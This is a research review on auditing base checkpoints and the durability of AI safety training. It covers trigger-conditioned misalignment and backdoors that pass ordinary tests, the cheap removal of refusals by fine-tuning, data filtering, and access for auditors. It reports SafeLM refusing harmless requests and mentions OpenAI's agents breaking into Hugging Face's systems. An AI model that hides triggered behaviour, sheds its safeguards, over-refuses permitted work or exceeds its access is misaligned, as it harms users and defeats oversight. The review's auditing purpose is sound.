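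A model can pass a safety test and still misbehave when the prompt looks different. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this using emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code makes a model harmful in unrelated conversations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight test questions and was about as truthful as the original GPT-4o.

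The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python code. With this prompt, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with or without the prompt. The corrective training had clearly removed most of the misalignment, but an auditor could easily miss what was left. Even with the right system prompt, an auditor would need about 730 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

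The effect was much stronger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples in one dataset. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time under the coding prompt, but less than 0.4% of the time without it. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" normally every time, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

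The original GPT-4o was a useful reference model here because it showed that the coding prompt alone didn't cause the bad answers, but OpenAI had already post-trained it. A base checkpoint would have been a worse choice, since it might continue the same prompt in many strange ways that have nothing to do with misalignment. An auditor also couldn't have learned from a base checkpoint to try coding or fishing prompts, but could have learned this from the fine-tuning data. For this claim, the post-training data would therefore be more useful than the base weights. No set of test prompts covers how a model's behaviour may change when someone deliberately fine-tunes its safeguards away.

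### Hidden behaviour

Passing any number of tests cannot show that a model has no hidden behaviour. If an auditor tries 10,000 prompts and finds no problems, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.03%. This limit does not apply to other kinds of prompt, such as ones that contain a backdoor's trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues give an example of how little training data can make a model misbehave only on certain prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset from earlier research that mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. The trained model behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When asked for its name in that format, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time.

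The researchers tried to prevent this by training new models with a system prompt about unexpected characters. Without a system prompt, these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, even when asked for the unusual format. With the training prompt restored, they made the claim in nearly all of their answers. Under a different prompt, which asked the model to be funny when roleplaying, some copies never made the claim and others made it up to 90% of the time, although the copies differed only in the random seed used for training. So even repeating the training faithfully may not reproduce a hidden behaviour.

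Neither the base checkpoint nor a proof of training would be enough to verify that safety training worked. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that GPT-4.1 had trained on exactly these examples, but each of the 90 answers would look harmless on its own. Model diffing might detect the new persona, but only if the auditor's texts activated that persona. Diffing could also miss anything already present in the base checkpoint.

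## Can safety training be undone, and do safeguards in pretraining last longer?

Anyone with a model's weights can remove most of its refusals with a small amount of further training. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data gives longer-lasting protection, at least in the fairly small models that researchers have tested. Safe behaviour learned in pretraining has proved less durable than filtering, because users can train it away too.

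### Removing refusals

Several research groups showed in 2023 and 2024 that they could remove refusals from open-weight models at low cost. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and adds that a company may weaken a model's safeguards without noticing when it fine-tunes the model on harmless data for its own business.

Other researchers then designed post-training safeguards to resist tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that these safeguards typically failed within a few hundred training steps (updates of the weights), and many within a few dozen.

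A company that runs a model on its own servers can also screen inputs and outputs and ban users. Someone who downloads the weights controls the software around them, so content filters and similar external safeguards are trivial to disable, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out.

### Measuring the safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in harmful capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski and her co-authors, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, estimate harmful capability by multiplying two scores:

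effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly on a test of knowledge related to biological weapons. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests the model complies with.

The researchers tested five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Compliance was typically below 5% with the safeguards and as high as 95% without them. Meta's safety training had therefore reduced the models' compliance without removing their knowledge.

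If compliance rose from 5% to 95% at every size, the largest model's score would rise by 0.77, from 0.04 to 0.81, and the smallest model's by 0.49, from 0.03 to 0.52. The larger model's score would rise more because it contains more knowledge. With safeguards on, the measured scores stayed below 0.05 for every Llama model except the 70-billion-parameter one, which already complied more often. A tester who looked only at the released versions would have seen almost no sign that risk grows with size. Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

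The absolute scores may overstate how dangerous the models are. Random guessing would get 25% of the accuracy questions right, and O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. The smallest model's 55% may therefore reflect little real knowledge, and its score of about 0.5 makes it look more dangerous than it probably is. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. The five Llama models also came from three releases, so size wasn't the only difference between them.

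One of the study's two methods for removing safeguards lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller drops in larger models. The other method barely lowered the quality of these answers.

Every model in the study had been through post-training, including those with their safeguards removed, so the safety gap measures the difference between an assistant and something close to a helpful-only model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) caution in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* that their method suits chat models and may need changes before it is used on base models.

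### Why safety training is shallow: the first few tokens

One explanation is that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, cite earlier research which found that it shifts a model's probabilities mostly over the first few tokens. The probability of a whole reply is a product:

p(reply) = p(opening) · p(rest | opening)

Suppose a base model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 20% of the time, and the post-trained version does so 98% of the time. Suppose also that both models continue the same way from the same opening, refusing after "I'm sorry" and answering after a willing start. Safety training would then have changed only how often the model opens with a refusal, and anything that reversed that change would bring back the base model's behaviour.

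This account fits what Lin and colleagues observed about replies that begin with "sorry", and the finding by Du and colleagues that removing a single direction from the activations of a Llama model almost eliminated its refusals. But it is about refusals in chat, and it explains less about an agent that chooses among many actions over a long task, where no single opening decides the outcome. It also doesn't explain why refusals should weaken when a company trains a model on something unrelated.

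### Why models drift back: elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a post-trained model tends to return to its pretraining behaviour when further training disturbs it, a tendency the paper calls elasticity. This explanation also covers unrelated training.

They treat the model as a program for compressing text. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits to record it, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 2 bits for 0.25. The average number of bits per token is the pretraining loss in different units, so it measures how well the model fits a text.

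A model of limited size can't fit everything perfectly. Ji and colleagues imagine it compressing three sets of data at once: the pretraining data D₁, the much smaller alignment data D₂, and a still smaller set D₃ from some later fine-tuning. The largest set has the most influence on the total, so the model does best overall by protecting its fit to D₁. They derive that as D₃ grows, the fit to the other two sets worsens at different rates:

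change in fit to D₂ ≈ k · change in fit to D₁, where k = |D₁| / |D₂|

The relation holds up to a constant factor. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, fine-tuning that raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 bits per token would raise the loss on the alignment examples by about 1 bit per token. A 1-bit increase means the model gives each token of its aligned replies, on average, half the probability it gave before.

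Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. Pulling on the pair puts the same force on both, and the stiffer spring stretches less. In their analogy, the size of a dataset is the stiffness, and the distance that the model moves away from that dataset is the stretch:

F ∝ |Dᵢ| · ΔKLᵢ

### Testing elasticity

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned three Llama base models in three stages and saved a snapshot after each stage. They then trained earlier snapshots on replies from later ones (going forward) and later snapshots on replies from earlier ones (going back). If a model resists moving away from its pretraining behaviour, going back should be easier. The training loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons. Between the first and third snapshots of Llama 2 7B trained on general instructions, for example, it was 0.167 going back and 0.235 going forward.

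In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe replies, then on a smaller number of unsafe ones. Models given more of the safe replies started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews in place of safe and unsafe replies. In both cases the decline was steep at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues interpret this as the model quickly returning to a state close to the base model, then resisting further change. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining.

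A serious weakness of the theory is that it assumes the model trains on all the data together. Developers train in stages, and the last stage has an influence out of proportion to its size. If only size mattered, a few million conversations would hardly affect a model already trained on trillions of tokens of web text, yet supervised fine-tuning alone can make a base model refuse almost all harmful requests. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is another assumption, about how the probability of different texts is distributed.

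The first experiment is weaker evidence than 27 results out of 27 may suggest. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the researchers give no margins of error for them. The loss also depends on how predictable the imitated replies are. If the earlier snapshots happened to write more predictable text, the loss would be lower when imitating them, even without any pull toward pretraining.

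In the second experiment, the models may simply have learned from the new examples. O'Brien and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using unrelated text. They used post-training to suppress a model's knowledge of certain topics in biology, then trained the model further on ordinary encyclopaedia text. The suppression quickly wore off. Nothing in the new text taught the missing biology, so the model must have retained that knowledge. Elasticity would predict this result, but so would a simpler explanation, that models forget whatever they learned most recently and least thoroughly.

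If Ji and colleagues are right that models tend to drift back toward their pretrained behavior, this tendency should help preserve safeguards added during pretraining, because the model would be drifting back toward safer behavior.

### What publishing the base adds to the risk

When a developer has already published the weights of its assistant, publishing the base model as well adds little to the risk of misuse. For example, someone who wanted a version of Arcee's Trinity Large without refusals could start from Trinity-Large-Preview, which already follows instructions and has had more training than TrueBase. Removing the refusals from Preview would probably be easier than turning TrueBase into a useful assistant.

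That could change if someone invented a post-training safeguard that really resisted tampering. The safeguard would protect only the assistant, and anyone could avoid it by starting from the public base. A developer who relied on it would therefore have a reason to withhold the base, a reason Arcee doesn't have today.

Publishing the base weights is riskier when a company otherwise offers its assistant only through an API. API users get the model's knowledge together with its refusals, the company's filters and the chance that somebody at the company will notice what they are doing. Publishing the weights would give them the knowledge without any of these safeguards. The company also couldn't reverse the release, because nobody can recall every copy of a published model.

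The usual counter-argument is that a base model is harder to use because it often strays from the request. A person with little skill might get nothing useful from it, and a model the size of TrueBase needs a server that few individuals own.

These obstacles matter less to skilled users. A few sample exchanges in the prompt make a base model answer more reliably, and *Refuse without Refusal* turned four base models into assistants with fewer than 1,300 public examples. Li and colleagues had a base model with 72 billion parameters write unsafe replies for testing safety classifiers. This shows that the model would produce such text, but not that the text was accurate enough to help anyone.

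No published experiment seems to have compared what people can do with a raw base model with what they can do with an assistant whose refusals have been removed. Until one does, it would be reasonable to treat the lack of instruction tuning as a delay for skilled users and a real barrier only for unskilled ones. The barrier is probably higher for long tasks that use tools, which depend more on post-training.

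### Filtering dangerous knowledge

A safeguard in pretraining would protect the base checkpoint and every model that people build from it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which is the main reason to expect this to work. If the pretraining data contains no dangerous knowledge, later training should have none to uncover.

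O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model went through 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of annealing but no instruction tuning, so all are base models. One trained on unfiltered data, and the others trained on data from which the researchers had removed text about biology topics that could serve as a stand-in for weapons knowledge.

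The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for a list of blocked terms, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. The second used a small language model to classify the remaining documents by whether they actually concerned the unwanted topics. This used less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents.

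To measure what the models knew, the researchers first removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format, where they never saw the options side by side. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense were about the same as the unfiltered model's.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Training on unrelated text did not change the filtered models' scores. An auditor could run the same kind of test on any base checkpoint. An ability that appears after a little further training was probably already in the model, and one that still hasn't appeared after a lot of training was probably missing.

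O'Brien and colleagues don't claim that this much resistance is enough. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of each model's original training data, and a person who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect finding good data to be the bigger obstacle. The harmless stand-in questions and documents they used had cost their creators over $200,000, and dangerous material would be harder to collect.

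Filtering failed when the researchers put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the abstract. A model that can search the web could make up for some of what it never learned. The harm may be limited, since a person could find the same page without the model, but the model might explain it better or combine it with other sources.

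Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, did stop models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no model in the study withstood the combination of further training and supplied information. The researchers also tried adding false biology documents to the data, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The false documents brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the questions, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject.

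### Newer results on filtering

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) both filtered out medical text and suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. At intervals, they adjusted the weights to raise the model's loss on that text, the reverse of ordinary training. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as many tokens of further training as one with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, though this trade-off improved with model size.

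*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies filtering to models that predict protein sequences instead of words. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The effect tended to be larger in bigger models. This is encouraging, but filtering may work differently for language models, because they can learn the same fact from a textbook, a news article or a forum post, and a filter has to catch all three.

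Policy documents have used these results. The *Singapore Consensus* repeats the tenfold figure for text about biological hazards. That figure appears to come from *Deep Ignorance*, so it isn't separate confirmation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls filtering one of the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone. It notes that researchers still don't know which training content leads to which capabilities.

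### SafeLM

Filtering works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. The main example is SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from *Safety Pretraining* (2025). Its developers filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data, rewrote some of it in a safer form and tagged some of the unsafe passages that remained. They also gave the model safety post-training and a text-generation method that uses the tags.

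O'Brien and colleagues tested several variants of SafeLM and found that they were not consistently more resistant to further training than unfiltered models. They suggest that whether filtering makes a model more resistant depends on what the filter is meant to remove. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never trains on them can't easily reconstruct it. Being rude or complying with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model can learn either from almost any text. Some exposure to harmful text may even help a model recognise what it should refuse.

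Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM, a rival to their own method. Like their other models, it refused almost all direct harmful requests. After further training on harmful examples, it complied with more than 75% of such requests, and with more than 60% when they used SafeLM's special way of generating text.

SafeLM also refused some harmless requests. It declined to write a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, saying this would be culturally inappropriate, and it refused to help with an advertisement for nappies. On 300 ordinary requests it scored 88.7% for helpfulness, compared with 93.7% for a standard model of the same size. It followed precise instructions correctly 13% of the time, against 27% for the standard model. Li and colleagues blame over-refusal for both results. That is plausible for the helpfulness score, but the gap in following instructions may also come from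 differences in post-training. SafeLM did better than the standard model on another test, where its answers beat a set of reference answers 38% of the time, against 23%.

### Safety reflection

In June 2026, Li and colleagues proposed leaving unsafe text in the pretraining data and teaching the model to judge it. They divided each document into segments of up to about 100 words. After each segment, a small classifier inserted a verdict of "Safe" or "Unsafe", along with the type of harm if the segment was unsafe. They placed an end-of-text token after each unsafe verdict, so the model also learned to stop there. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this data, then added the same kind of verdicts to the fine-tuning data.

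On a set of prompts that invite a base model to complete harmful text, the ordinary base model produced harmful completions 9.89% of the time, compared with 2.92% for the base model with safety reflection. The rate was 1.01% for a variant whose verdicts came with a short hint linking one segment to the next. The ordinary model's rate was already low, probably in part because the researchers pretrained on filtered educational web pages.

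The table shows how often four post-trained versions of the model complied with harmful requests when an attack targeted the opening of the reply.

| Stage with safety reflections | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Neither | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

On this test, reflections in pretraining helped only when post-training also included them. Ordinary post-training erased the whole benefit, even though the model had trained on reflections throughout its 100 billion tokens of pretraining. This is hard to reconcile with a simple version of elasticity, in which behaviour from pretraining should prevail over later training. The good result from including reflections in both stages also supports the first-tokens account, since a model that keeps checking itself can stop after a bad start.

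The protection depends on who controls the fine-tuning. Li and colleagues designed the method for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers. The company can mix a little safety data into each customer's dataset and prompt the model to begin every reply with a verdict. With both measures, the model complied with none of the harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning and with 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, as with downloaded weights, it complied with 20.75% and 79.5% respectively, and the variant with hints didn't prevent the increase.

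Safety reflection also makes a base checkpoint less useful as a baseline. If an auditor found that such a model stopped before producing harmful text, the result would reflect the classifier's labels as well as what the model learned from the web. The same applies to any attempt to shape behaviour in pretraining, including the documents about well-behaved AI systems that Tice and colleagues used.

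### Can models work out what the filter removed?

Li and colleagues argue that even perfectly safe data can produce unsafe abilities. To show this, they built an artificial world of texts about invented drugs and their effects. They treat the statement that a drug causes heart failure as harmless, because a patient may need to know it, but treat naming such a drug for someone who wants to cause heart failure as harmful.

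The researchers removed all texts of the harmful kind and trained a model with 135 million parameters on the rest. After post-training, the model refused direct harmful requests. But it answered 30.6% of them under attacks on the opening of its reply, and 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned which drugs cause which effects and could work backward from an effect to a drug. Removing all mention of unsafe effects brought both rates close to zero, but general accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

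That drop overstates how much strict filtering harms general performance. The general test included questions about harmful side effects, so it partly tested the model on facts the researchers had removed. O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole topics and found no loss on unrelated subjects. But the example shows why a filter has to cover the facts from which a model could infer an answer, and nobody has a complete list of those facts for real science.

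### Has anyone shown this at frontier scale?

No published experiment comes close to the scale of the leading models. The table lists the main safeguards researchers have put into pretraining.

| Safeguard | Size of model | Held up against | Gave way to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9B | Up to 300 million tokens of further training | Information in the prompt |
| Filtering with suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1B | Over 20 times as much further training as filtering alone | Eventually, enough further training |
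| SafeLM | 1.7B | Direct harmful requests | Further training |
| Safety reflection (Li and colleagues) | 1.7B; up to 4B in some tests | Attacks through the prompt; fine-tuning that the company controls | Fine-tuning that the user controls |

O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none had explained what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Some frontier models may therefore already have this safeguard, but outsiders can't tell how well it works.

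Filtering could be harder for larger models, because they are usually trained on more data and more dangerous text would get past the filter. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns a dangerous topic and the filter misses 5% of them. About 3 million dangerous tokens would remain in the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used. In Trinity Large's 17 trillion, 85 million would remain, more than a quarter of the amount that the filtered models withstood in further training. A more capable model may also be better at inferring what was removed. However, filtering affected the larger protein models more than the smaller ones, which suggests the opposite.

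A direct test would require two large models that differ only in whether their pretraining data was filtered, and the second model alone would be expensive. A cheaper option for a developer that has already filtered its data is to let outsiders try to undo the filter's effect by further training the base checkpoint, and to publish how much training that took.

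## Who should get base checkpoints, and on what terms?

A developer that has already published its assistant's weights has little reason to withhold the matching base checkpoint, because releasing it adds little to the risk of misuse. A developer that keeps its assistant on its own servers would risk more by releasing the base, but it could still let approved researchers test the base on those servers and let auditors compare the weights on its premises. Under the access frameworks published in 2026, developers would provide helpful-only models and checkpoints, but the checkpoints need not include the base.

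### Four ways to give access

| Arrangement | What an auditor can do with the base checkpoint | What can leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Run any test on the weights, including further training, for as long as they like | The whole model, permanently |
| Gated download, for applicants the developer approves | The same | The whole model, if one approved user passes on a copy |
| Research API | Send prompts; see token probabilities and activations, or fine-tune, if the developer offers these | Details of the architecture, memorised text, and outputs that a rival could train on |
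| Supervised work on the developer's premises | Potentially everything, including the training data, within agreed limits | Whatever the auditors see and remember |

An auditor can measure refusals or sample a base model many times with access only to prompts and replies. Tests of calibration and memorisation require token probabilities, and crosscoders require activations. To check whether one model was derived from another, or to decompose the difference between their weights, an auditor needs the weights of both.

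The details of an API can rule out a test that it seems to allow. To find out whether a base model has memorised a page, an auditor needs the probability the model assigns to each word on the page. Many interfaces return probabilities only for the words the model chose, or for the few most likely ones, and if even one value is missing, the auditor can't calculate the probability of the whole page. An auditor comparing a base model with the assistant built from it must also be able to send the assistant plain text, without the chat template.

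A developer can support deeper tests through an API without handing over the model. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) points out that researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads a property off a model's activations, without seeing the activations. Similarly, a developer could run an auditor's weight comparison on its own servers and return only the score. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had loaded the right two models.

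Even limited access can reveal details about a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026), a review of access methods, cites work in which researchers used log probabilities to infer details of a model's size and architecture. A base model served through an API would probably also reveal more of its training text than a chat model would.

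Auditors can investigate most deeply when they work on the developer's premises, but the developer controls the conditions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor who studied a base checkpoint on such terms might have access to every weight and still be unable to publish an important finding.

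### What access frameworks ask for

Bucknall and Trager came close to asking for base checkpoints in 2023, when they recommended that developers build research APIs with features including access to "model families". These are sets of related models that differ in a systematic way, such as in size or in "whether and how they have been fine-tuned", so a base model and its assistant would qualify. They made the recommendation after reviewing 66 papers on AI safety and interviewing 12 researchers.

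They also found a case in which researchers had needed such a pair. A group studying the effects of instruction tuning left out a comparison between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, because it couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the two models, or even whether they shared a base.

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. Each level includes everything in the one before.

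| Level | Access to the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and replies, including from checkpoints and helpful-only versions; written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tuning, sampling settings, log probabilities, the filters' responses | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the evaluator's own loss function; the filters themselves | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

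"Checkpoints" here means versions of the model from various points during training. A company could include the base model, but it could also meet the description with two snapshots from the middle of post-training. At AL1 an auditor would get only text from the checkpoint, so a memorisation test would require AL2. None of the three lists includes comparing the weights of two models. The levels also cover information about the model and the time allowed, which should be at least 20 business days. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

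*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes auditing whole companies, with four levels of assurance. The first takes weeks or a few months, costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and gives auditors API access to several checkpoints and variants. The second costs $1 million or more and adds deeper access to the systems, samples of training logs and part of the training data. The third would give auditors access to all of a company's models and training data over several years, so it would cover base checkpoints. But Brundage and colleagues consider the third and fourth levels not yet feasible.

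Their list of useful kinds of access includes versions with few safeguards, such as helpful-only models. A separate entry covers "model families and lineage", including the history of checkpoints. Because that entry is listed under information about the system, while helpful-only models are listed under access to it, a company could read the lineage entry as a request for a list of checkpoints rather than a chance to run them.

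Both frameworks have good reason to ask for helpful-only models, which are better for measuring dangerous abilities. But an auditor who wants to know what post-training changed should explicitly ask for the final base checkpoint rather than rely on a general clause about checkpoints.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, has a similar gap. Signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring signatories to let evaluators test the versions with the fewest safety mitigations, and therefore probably to provide checkpoints and helpful-only variants. The Code's example of such a version is a helpful-only model, if one exists.

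A base checkpoint arguably has even fewer mitigations, because no one has trained it to be safe, although a developer that had filtered dangerous text out of the pretraining data could reply that its base already contains a safeguard. A developer could also follow the example by providing a helpful-only model, without ever showing anyone the base. These provisions cover only access for evaluators, so they don't settle how the AI Act treats a base checkpoint that a developer publishes before any post-training.

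### How much does deeper access help?

Companies and auditors have argued about access with little evidence of how much each additional level of access helps an audit. Goyal and colleagues measured this for three audit tasks in November 2026. For each task, they trained a probe to perform the audit and varied its access to the audited model, the number of queries it got, and its size. The number of queries represents the auditor's data, and the probe's size represents the auditor's computing power.

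The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The second involved using the probe to detect when a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The third was to tell whether a language model's reply was a lie. The scores for the second and third tasks are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

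| Task | Models audited | With outputs only | What seeing inside added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Accurate, given enough queries and a large probe | Reduced the error by 0.01–0.03 |
| Swapped responses | 1,500 small classifiers | 0.50 | 0.08 from the logit, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first |
| Lies | Four language models, 24 to 72 billion parameters | 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model | 0.13 on average from the layer nearest the output; 0.01 or less from each further layer |

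The first task measured a fairness gap, which is a property of a model's outputs, so more outputs help more than access to its internals. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. In the second task, the developer chose a false response that looked plausible, so auditors could not tell from the output alone that it was false.

When detecting lies, access and data could partly replace each other. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the hidden layers, 0.92 with access to one layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts. Goyal and colleagues conclude that an auditor who can't get deeper access might negotiate for more data or computing power instead.

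Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful about such trades, arguing that some problems, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. The two papers disagree less than it seems, because they consider different trades. Extra queries helped Goyal and colleagues when the outputs carried some trace of the answer, but did not help with the swapped responses when the probe saw only the predictions. A backdoor with an unknown trigger resembles the second case.

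The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the detectors for two of the models did no better than guessing. Deeper access made the results there slightly worse, perhaps because the detector had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor with full access to a model's internals could therefore build a detector that looks excellent but misses the lies that matter. Many of the charted scores are the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they are probably slightly too high.

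The study did not vary access to a base checkpoint. Its steps go from one finished model's output to its hidden layers, and Goyal and colleagues leave weights and training data to future work. They cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective and a team with only API access didn't. That result doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, or whether access to an earlier checkpoint would help.

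Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoor experiment is more relevant because they ran their method with and without Llama 2's base model as a reference. The base model made a large difference for some of the five models and none for others, although the models were small and researchers had planted the backdoors.

Researchers could use the framework from Goyal and colleagues to answer the question more generally. They could train one lie detector on the assistant's activations and another on the difference between the assistant's activations and the base's, using the same transcripts and probe size. If the second detected unfamiliar lies better, auditors would have a specific reason to ask for the base. Otherwise, they could use their bargaining power for something else.

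### The case for and against publishing

In the summer of 2026, American companies and officials argued about open-weight models. Most of the arguments also apply to base checkpoints, though nobody in the Axios report *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* singled them out.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that once weights are public the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. The point about revoking access applies equally to base checkpoints and assistants. The point about safeguards matters less, because a base checkpoint has few to update and anyone holding an assistant's weights can strip out its refusals anyway. OpenAI said that it sees open models as part of "democratizing access" but wants a national framework for them, without explaining how one would work. It also warned against distillation, but this is a weak reason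 to withhold weights in particular, because a rival can distil a model through an ordinary API.

David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, replied that safety rules for open models could amount to regulatory capture by protecting the largest companies from competitors. Both companies sell closed models and would gain from such rules, which is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't make Amodei wrong about recall.

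Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, was worried about losing access to Chinese open-weight models, because researchers can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. Bucknall and Trager's findings support his concern. In their sample, 10 of the 18 papers by academics relied on open-source models, and only one used a model that the researchers or their organisation had built. At company laboratories, 26 of 37 papers used the company's own models. Academics also reported dropping whole projects because they lacked access.

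Public weights also let others repeat an experiment years later. A firm can use them to do its own alignment training, as VentureBeat suggested for TrueBase.

Brundage and colleagues take a middle position. They don't think companies should check their own work, but they consider many details of frontier models legitimately confidential. They would rather have independent auditors examine those details in private and publish conclusions. The public could then learn whether a company's claims are accurate. These audits wouldn't help a university group with an idea no auditor had thought of, or a bank that wanted to train its own assistant.

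Closed developers have a stronger trade-secret reason to withhold a base checkpoint than open developers do. Pretraining and mid-training took most of Olmo 3's training time, so a rival that obtained a comparable base could skip most of the work. If the assistant's weights are already public, a rival can start from those, so the developer gives away much less by also releasing the base.

### GPT-4's base model

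OpenAI once gave some outsiders a closed base model to study, according to people on internet forums. In the discussion thread *Impressions from base GPT-4*, the questioner writes that OpenAI gave access "very selectively for research purposes". One user who replied had impressions to share but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the model's outputs. In 2026, a forum commenter remembered the access as generous and added that most outsiders didn't care about the base model because it was much less useful than the post-trained one. These are informal recollections, and they may describe different periods.

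If they are broadly right, a leading company has already been willing to let outsiders use the base version of its best model without releasing the weights. The wait for permission suggests that auditors should first settle their right to publish what the model writes. An auditor who needs the developer's consent for that can learn a lot from the model, but can't give the public an independent finding. Bucknall and Trager also ask developers to keep a model available to researchers after newer ones come out, which would matter for base models too.

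OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* focuses on two versions of the model and deliberately leaves out a comparison with the base model, so readers can't tell how much of the reported improvement in safety came from post-training as a whole and how much came from its last part.

### Small public stand-ins

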